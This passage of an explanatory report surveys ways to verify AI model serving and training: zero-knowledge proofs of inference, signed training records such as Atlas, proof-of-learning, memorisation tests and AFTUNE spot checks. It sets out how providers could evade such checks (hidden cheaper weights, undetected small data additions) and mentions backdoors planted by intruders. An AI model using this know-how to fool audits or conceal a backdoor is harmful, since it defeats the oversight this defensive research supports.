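| FlashProve-Next, 153 checks | Qwen3, 0.6 billion | One RTX 6000D GPU | Bad work below half of each pool, with hidden weights | 570 seconds, or 103 times inference |
| Path sampling, Anchuri and colleagues | ResNet-18 and Llama 2, 7 billion | Commodity hardware | Values along random paths; does not hide the model | Milliseconds |

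Prefill is the stage in which a model processes the prompt before writing its answer. Song reports that FlashProve's proving time per GPU is 71 to 93 times the prefill time on a server of eight H100s. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports a similar range of 70 to 95 times.

These ratios assume that the provider proves many requests together. FlashProve handles about 111 tokens a second in batches of 24, or roughly nine seconds for each text of 1,024 tokens. *Maverick* (2026) reports that a single proof takes 58.8 seconds to make and about 21 seconds to check. The paper describes a method that needs less computation, in which the customer's computer delegates the matrix multiplications to the server and checks the results itself. The server does no extra work, but the customer has to store 3.3 gigabytes of data for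 Llama 4.

Sable costs only about 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens, but its proof is about 135 megabytes and takes 19 seconds to check on one processor core. That may suit an auditor but would be impractical for every chatbot reply. Because the proofs gradually reveal the weights, Solberg recommends Sable for models whose weights are already public. DeepProve's proofs take at most 3.7 seconds to check, and spreading the work over several machines raised its speed to 1,855 tokens a minute.

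FlashProve-Next's ratio of 103 probably understates the overhead for a busy service, because Song compares the proof with a GPU that serves one customer at a time. On another GPU, the same model produced 356 tokens a second for one request and 8,468 for 32 requests together, so each token in the batch took about 24 times less GPU time. The ratio may improve for larger models because the number of checks does not grow with the model, although each check becomes bigger. The largest model for which Song has proved a full reply with hidden weights has 4 billion weights, and that proof used only a small development sample of checks. The mathematical argument that this faster version reveals nothing is also unfinished.

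Song suggests reducing the computing needed for proofs by having the provider commit to every answer but prove only a random 1 per cent. Because each proof takes 103 times as much computing as inference, this would still roughly double the total, or increase it much more on a busy server. A provider that cheated on 1,000 answers would have about a 1 in 23,000 chance that none of them were selected for proof. This would strongly deter routine cheating, but customers would receive no proof for 99 per cent of answers.

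The overhead of these proofs is falling quickly, however. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a talk by Bing-Jyue Chen of the University of Illinois on the previous two years' progress. The report calls real-time proofs for frontier models increasingly plausible in the coming years. For now, hardware attestation slows a well-configured server by only a few per cent, so proofs make most sense where a customer or regulator cannot rely on the hardware and is willing to pay for more assurance.

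### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof connects an answer to a commitment, but the customer still has to know which model the commitment stands for. Anyone can check this if the weights are open. Solberg's commitment is a Merkle root that outsiders can recompute from the published model, because the program that converts the model to integers always produces the same result. If the weights are closed, only the company can check, so it could commit to a cheaper model, publish that commitment under the expensive model's name, and give valid proofs for every answer.

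Knowing a model's size does not guarantee that its answers took the expected amount of computation. Song describes work by Gong, Liu and Li, who showed in 2026 that when a model's architecture is public but its weights are hidden, a provider could commit to weights that need far less computation than the architecture suggests. The proofs would still be valid because the answers would come from the committed weights.

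Imamura's design links a safety test to a deployed model through a shared hash. A commitment could also link them, within the limits of the threshold, if the tester demanded proofs during the evaluation and customers later received proofs for the same commitment. FlashProve-Next would also tie the test report to the operator's hidden instructions. The company would have to publish the commitment before the evaluation and keep using it afterwards. Frequent updates would soon make the test report outdated.

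Anchuri and colleagues mention a related abuse called fairwashing, in which a provider shows auditors an unbiased model and gives users a biased one. Proofs for a shared commitment would expose the switch, but showing that the audited model was unbiased would still depend on the quality of the audit.

The commitment also reveals nothing about how the company trained the model. Anchuri and colleagues assume that someone has already certified the training, and their protocol checks only that the answers come from the certified model.

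## Checking claims about how a model was trained

Outsiders usually want to check one of three kinds of claim about a model's training. An inclusion claim is that the developer used certain data, such as a set of conversations that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests. An exclusion claim is that the developer used no other data. This matters to publishers who want to know whether a model was trained on their books, and to customers who want to know whether it was trained on benchmark questions. A procedure claim is that the developer followed a stated process, such as staying under a compute limit or completing a particular stage of safety training.

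Good evidence for one of these claims can be worthless for another. A developer might prove that it trained a model on a licensed library, even though it had also trained that model on pirated books a month earlier. C2PA's dataset credential doesn't help much, because it relies on the developer's word for all three claims. Some researchers have instead had someone or something other than the developer sign the training record, while others have looked for evidence in the computation itself.

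### Atlas and the machine as signer

*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes a system from Intel Labs in which the machine that does the training signs the record. It is meant for developers who rent computing power from a cloud company, which could save money by shortening the training or skipping steps. The developer might never find out.

Suppose the laboratory that made the invented model Heron rents servers to fine-tune it. The cloud company runs the training program inside a TEE, with an Atlas program called the attestation client beside it. The client hashes everything that goes in, including Heron's weights, the new data and the settings, and has each item checked against its expected hash. During the run it logs the configuration and the changes to the weights. At the end it hashes the new weights and signs a record with a key that the TEE generated. In simplified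 form:

record = Sign(TEE key, (H(inputs), H(outputs), H(earlier records), software measurement, settings))

The hashes of earlier records link one stage to the next, as in C2PA's chain. The prototype writes its records as C2PA manifests and adds them to an extended version of Sigstore's public log, so nobody can replace one later without detection. Anyone checking the fine-tuned model verifies the signatures and file hashes, then the hardware's report on which software ran, and then follows the chain back as far as they think necessary.

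In C2PA's chain, the company that fine-tuned weights *w* on data *e* to get *v* only states that it did so. An Atlas record is backed by a report from the processor that a known program took in *w* and *e* and produced *v*. If that program reads nothing except the listed inputs, the record also supports an exclusion claim, but only for that stage. If Heron had no record, the chain would begin with Heron, and nobody could tell what data had gone into it.

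The researchers tested Atlas while fine-tuning BERT, an older language model still in wide use, and a BGE reranker, which sorts search results by relevance, in versions built on models with about 2 billion weights. Atlas added less than 8 per cent to training time in every test, mostly from generating manifests. Caching and parallel checks cut verification time by up to half. Spoczynski and colleagues call the performance tests preliminary and give no separate figure for the reranker, so the 8 per cent is only a rough guide.

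It is an even rougher guide to large training runs. Developers train the largest models on thousands of GPUs spread over many machines, but the prototype relies on a TEE in Intel CPUs. Support for attesting GPUs was still a problem when the researchers wrote, and they left coordinating TEEs across several machines to future work.

Atlas assumes that the cloud company, the hub that stores the files and the model's developer may cheat. It also assumes that the hardware works as designed and that the people who run the log and do the checking are honest. It excludes side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signs such as a chip's timing, physical attacks on the hardware, attacks that block the network, and attempts by users to manipulate or copy the finished model. As with attested servers, excluding physical attacks leaves a large gap when the suspect has the machine in its own building.

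### Two simpler designs from 2026

*AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) uses a neutral platform to train the model instead of relying on a TEE. Developers upload data, a starting model and settings, but can't run their own code. The platform hashes everything involved in the training and signs an AI bill of materials, an inventory of what went into the model. Producing the inventory took about 0.4 seconds, whether the training lasted 13 seconds or nearly four minutes.

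The prototype, however, handles only fixed jobs in the TensorFlow software library, such as sorting images into categories, and it does not detect poisoned data if the format is valid. Vandendriessche and colleagues imagine a government consumer protection agency backing such a service. That could work for a small company with a medical image classifier, for example. But a leading AI developer probably wouldn't hand its data to an outside platform and give up its own training code, and the platform probably wouldn't have enough chips to train the developer's models.

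In *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) propose a gate for organisations that take in models trained by others. The gate admits, quarantines or blocks each model, partly according to signed claims about its data, code, software environment, settings, hardware and training logs. Each claim is tied to the hash of the model's files, so nobody can attach it to another model. Missing evidence can send a model to quarantine, which might push suppliers to keep better records. But a supplier could still sign a false claim about the training data. The four-page position paper describes a planned evaluation but reports no results.

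### Why a hash can't settle it

Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, raise an objection to all such records. Someone who distrusts a signed program can rebuild it from its source code and compare hashes, as Debian's developers do. Trained models can't be checked this way, because the rounding differences that complicate proofs of inference grow over millions of training steps, so two runs of the same procedure on the same machines produce different weights.

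If an intruder in the training cluster plants a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a certain trigger sets off, the model still gets a valid record because the legitimate system signs it. An outsider couldn't detect the tampering by repeating the training on clean machines and comparing hashes, because the hashes would differ even if the original training had been clean. Cesarano and Monperrus conclude that signing frameworks only move the problem: "The trust anchor shifts from the artifact to the attestor".

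Signed records still require trust in the signer. AIBoMGen's inventory is only as reliable as the platform that signs it. With Atlas, the attestor is a chip and a measured program, so a verifier has less to trust than a whole company but still has to trust the chip and the program.

Their description of training as "inherently non-reproducible" goes too far. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites 2024 work by Srivastava, Arora and Boneh that made training on real hardware deterministic enough for an auditor to replay, although the auditor needs as much computing power as the developer had.

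Cesarano and Monperrus suggest using hashes to check the repeatable steps, such as data preparation and quantisation, and attestation for the training itself. Hash checks may be hard to apply to quantisation in practice, since Liu and Tsai found that publishers rarely record enough for anyone to rebuild a quantised file. Another suggestion is to accept a repeated training run if its result falls within the expected range of variation. Researchers had already tried a similar check in 2021 on short stretches of a run.

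### Re-running selected steps

Training changes a model's weights *W* in small steps. At each step the program takes a batch of data, computes the gradient *g*, which shows how to change each weight to reduce the model's error, and adjusts the weights:

*W*ᵢ = *W*ᵢ₋₁ − η*g*ᵢ

The learning rate η sets the size of the adjustment. Rounding differences have little time to grow over a short series of steps, so a second run should end close to the first.

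Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, turned this into a test. During training, the developer saves checkpoints and logs the settings and the order in which it uses the data. A verifier later picks some of the checkpoints, re-runs the steps that followed each one and compares the result with the next saved checkpoint. With *C*ₖ₋₁ and *C*ₖ for two successive checkpoints, *R* for the result of the re-run and ‖ ‖ for the distance between two sets of weights, one version of the comparison is:

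error = ‖*R* − *C*ₖ‖ ÷ ½(‖*R* − *C*ₖ₋₁‖ + ‖*C*ₖ − *C*ₖ₋₁‖)

If the weights moved about 10 units between the checkpoints and the re-run ended 0.2 units from the saved result, the error is 2 per cent. The verifier accepts the segment if the error is below a tolerance, which it can set by measuring how much the results differ between honest runs of the same training.

Jia and colleagues wanted to settle disputes over who had trained a stolen model, and to help developers who outsource training to machines they don't trust. They argued that their scheme was secure because forging a plausible training history would take at least as much work as training the model. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) reports that later work undermined this assumption by exposing weaknesses in the scheme.

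The scheme was in any case poorly suited to checking claims about data. Jia and colleagues designed it to catch people who hadn't done the work of training a model. A developer hiding a dataset has done that work, and may be willing to do more to keep the dataset secret.

Even so, *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), a proposal for a public trust that supplies training data, would use proof-of-learning to support an exclusion claim. The worry is that a developer might train first on privately scraped data and then on the trust's. The trust would re-run training steps itself or hire verifiers legally bound to secrecy. Re-running every step would mean repeating the whole training, so in practice the trust would have to check a sample and accept some uncertainty.

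### What a model remembers of its data

Choi and colleagues set a higher standard. They aim for a protocol that a developer could not fool even by spending more on a false account than the original training cost. They assume that a verifier may see the developer's data, code and checkpoints and will keep them secret.

One part of the protocol stops the developer from inventing a different dataset to fit a finished model. Before training, the developer hashes all *n* documents and combines the hashes with a random number *r* to get a seed:

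*s* = H(H(*d*₁), …, H(*d*ₙ), *r*)

The seed determines both the random starting weights and the order of the training documents. If the developer later changes a single character of one document in its account of the training data, the seed changes and produces a completely different document order, which is inconsistent with the saved checkpoints.

To see whether the order does fit, the verifier looks at what the model remembers. The loss measures how badly a model predicts a text. For a document *d* and a checkpoint *W*, the researchers define memorisation as:

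M(*d*, *W*) = average loss on held-back texts − loss on *d*

Choi and colleagues found that memorisation of a document is usually highest at the checkpoint right after the model trained on it, and then fades. A genuine training history therefore shows a peak at the expected checkpoint for each portion of the data, which made-up checkpoints lack. Testing 1 per cent of the documents is enough to see the pattern. Choi and colleagues estimate that the tests use 1.3 per cent as much computing as training, assuming that running a model takes a third as much computing as training it. The verifier can then use more computing to re-run any segments that look suspicious.

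The experiments used a GPT-2 language model with 124 million weights, trained for the study on about 8.8 billion tokens, and published checkpoints of Pythia models with up to 1 billion weights. The pattern was clearer in larger models, which is encouraging, but it weakened towards the end of training.

The evidence for inclusion claims is fairly good. The memorisation test could detect when a developer had left out as little as 5 per cent of a segment's declared data. Exclusion claims are much harder to check, because verifiers can't test a model's memory of texts they don't know about. The researchers secretly added data to one segment of the GPT-2 run, either 50 per cent more text of the same sort or 5 per cent from the code-sharing site GitHub. The memorisation test did not detect the additions, but the weights had changed by a suspiciously large amount in that segment, and a re-run confirmed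 that the declared account of the training was false.

Choi and colleagues concede that smaller additions would go undetected, and that their method cannot yet detect copyright violations or planted backdoors. It would therefore be of little use to a publisher looking for one book, or a customer worried about a few hundred test questions. The method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from attempts at tasks, because the data don't exist before training starts. This is a serious gap because developers now use reinforcement learning heavily.

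Few developers would hand over their data, code and weights. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) suggests running the checks on a computer cluster that both sides trust, with no outside connection and no permanent storage. The verifier would receive hashes and a result, but not the underlying files. Choi and colleagues favour a similar arrangement. Somebody would still have to build the cluster, using hardware that can reproduce parts of the original training run.

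### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof of training would let the developer keep the dataset and weights secret. The developer commits to a dataset and to the final weights, then proves that a stated algorithm produces those weights from that dataset. If the proven statement also fixes the starting weights, no other data can have entered the computation, so the proof supports claims about inclusion, exclusion and procedure. Because the dataset stays hidden, an outsider would need separate evidence of what it contained. For example, a publisher would want proof that its book was not in the committed dataset.

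The difficulty is the computing time. In 2023 Garg and colleagues produced what Liang and colleagues call the first practical protocols of this kind, for logistic regression, a simple statistical technique. When Liang and colleagues re-ran the published code on a model with about 1,000 weights, the commitment step took just over an hour and the proof took another ten minutes.

Abbaszadeh and colleagues extended proofs of training to deep neural networks in 2024 with a system called Kaizen. The largest Kaizen example in Liang and colleagues' comparison is an image-recognition network with 10.1 million weights. Checking a proof takes about an eighth of a second, but making one takes 882 seconds for each training iteration. Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 training run had 18,000 steps. Proving that many iterations would take about six months for the image-recognition network, and GPT-2 has twelve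 times as many weights.

Liang and colleagues published a much faster system, zkLLMPoT, in October 2026. It proves a model's test score, although they call it a proof of training. The developer commits to the finished weights, an auditor then chooses some texts, and the developer proves how well the committed model predicts them. The proof doesn't cover the training itself, so proving time doesn't depend on how long the training lasted. The researchers report 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for 13 billion. They added up separate measurements of the main operations on artificial inputs and estimated some of the times from curves, so a complete proof might take longer.

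In the Coalition for Secure AI's terms, this is a property claim. Liang and colleagues warn against reading a certificate as a broader guarantee of a model's provenance. Still, the developer must fix the weights before it learns what the auditor will ask, so it can't train for the test as it could in Imamura's attested audits.

The system can also give a hint about what data a model was trained on. If the model predicts the text of a publisher's book unusually well, the developer may have trained it on that book. Poor prediction would not rule this out, because models forget much of their training data.

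### Spot checks on fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is easier to check than training from scratch because it is a smaller job. In *Trusting What You Cannot See*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) mention VeriLoRA, a zero-knowledge system for language models that covers only LoRA adapters. Their own system, AFTUNE, can handle full fine-tuning because it does not attempt a complete proof. It is for customers who send data to a company to fine-tune a model whose weights they will never see.

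AFTUNE divides training into blocks, each covering a few layers of the model and a few steps. During training, the company stores the numbers at the edges of each block and sends the customer their hashes. Afterwards, the customer chooses some blocks, and a TEE on the company's side re-runs only those. The TEE checks the stored numbers against the hashes and checks that its results match the stored numbers within a tolerance. It never has to hold the whole model, so a TEE on an ordinary processor is enough.

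The company can't know in advance which blocks the customer will choose. If 100 of 1,000 blocks are false and the customer checks 10 at random, the chance of finding at least one is about

1 − (1 − 0.1)¹⁰ ≈ 65 per cent

The largest model tested was Qwen3-14B, with about 14 billion weights. Recording made its training 11 to 28 per cent slower, depending on block size, and checking one block took between 30 seconds and two minutes. Storage may be the bigger obstacle. The records for 2,048 training samples took 179 to 304 gigabytes, so a job with 100,000 samples would need roughly 9 to 15 terabytes if storage grew in proportion.

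The customer should choose which blocks to check based on the fraud they suspect. Jin and colleagues calculated detection rates for Llama-3.1-8B. Checking 5 per cent of blocks would have a 99.3 per cent chance of catching a company that had skipped half the training steps. If the company had tampered with a tenth of the training samples, checking 20 per cent of all blocks at random would have only a 36 per cent chance of catching it. Checking 10 per cent of the blocks where data enter the model would raise that chance to 98 per cent.

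A check that tolerates small numerical differences may miss harmful changes that fall within the tolerance. In the researchers' tests on training, harmful changes to the weights were orders of magnitude larger than ordinary rounding error. When they used AFTUNE to check a model's answers, however, the gap was too small in the common 16-bit number format, so they recommend at least 32 bits for that purpose.

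AFTUNE supports all three kinds of claim, with a stated chance of detection, because the customer knows the exact dataset and has its hashes. A publisher outside the arrangement doesn't know the dataset or have its hashes. The check also starts from a base model whose hash the company has published, so it can't cover how the company trained that model. In addition, the trusted execution environment (TEE) is on the premises of the company under suspicion.

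### Which method supports which claim

| Method | Developer used certain data | Developer used no other data | Developer followed the procedure | Largest model and reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas | Yes, if the hardware is sound | Only for stages with a record | Yes, if the hardware is sound | About 2 billion weights; under 8% more training time |
| AIBoMGen | On the platform's word | On the platform's word, for its own run | On the platform's word | Small TensorFlow models; 0.4 seconds per record |
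| Training-data tests, Choi and colleagues | Good statistical evidence | Only against large additions | Partly, by re-running segments | 1 billion weights; 1.3% of training compute, plus re-runs |
| Kaizen | Proved | Proved for the stated run | Proved | 10.1 million weights; 882 seconds per iteration |
| zkLLMPoT | A hint at most | No | No | 13 billion weights, partly estimated; 131 seconds |
| AFTUNE | By random checks | By random checks, for fine-tuning only | By random checks | 14 billion weights; 11–28% more training time |

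Kaizen offers the strongest guarantee and is the furthest from practical use. Nobody seems to have applied any of these methods to the full training of a model as large as today's commercial models.

Claims that a dataset excludes certain material would remain hard to verify even if the proofs required little computation, because the methods work on files and people usually care about content. A dataset can leave out a publisher's books and still contain web pages that quote them at length, so someone has to decide whether those quotations make the claim false.

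### Evaluators inside the company

A person with enough access can look for things that nobody recorded. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access much like an employee's. The company compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

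Once a validator has confirmed the developer's signature on a list of training data and matched every hash, it can do nothing more. An evaluator inside the company can ask the engineers whether the list is complete and whether it omits earlier runs. With enough access, the evaluator can also compare the list with the data on the company's storage systems, or the declared computing with the cluster logs. These checks don't prove that the developer used no other data, but keeping up a false account would require many employees and several sets of internal records to agree, which is much harder than signing one false statement.

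People can also judge aspects of training that cannot be hashed. For example, when a record shows that a stage of safety training took place, an evaluator can ask whether the staff took it seriously or cut it short to meet a release date.

The arrangement has limits. Six people can't follow everything at a company of Anthropic's size, and even employees don't see all of it. METR is mainly concerned with dangerous capabilities and loss of control, so it is unlikely to look for publishers' books in training data. Anthropic also granted this access voluntarily, whereas the law requires banks to admit their examiners. Outsiders still have to trust METR's judgement, so Cesarano and Monperrus's objection that signed records move trust to another attestor applies here too, although METR can ask follow-up questions.

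Hashes published during training would help evaluators confirm that they had been shown the original files. Evaluators with access like METR's might also be able to run the tests that Choi and colleagues designed, without any files leaving the company. Those tests require a verifier who can see the data, code and checkpoints, which almost nobody outside an AI company is allowed to see.
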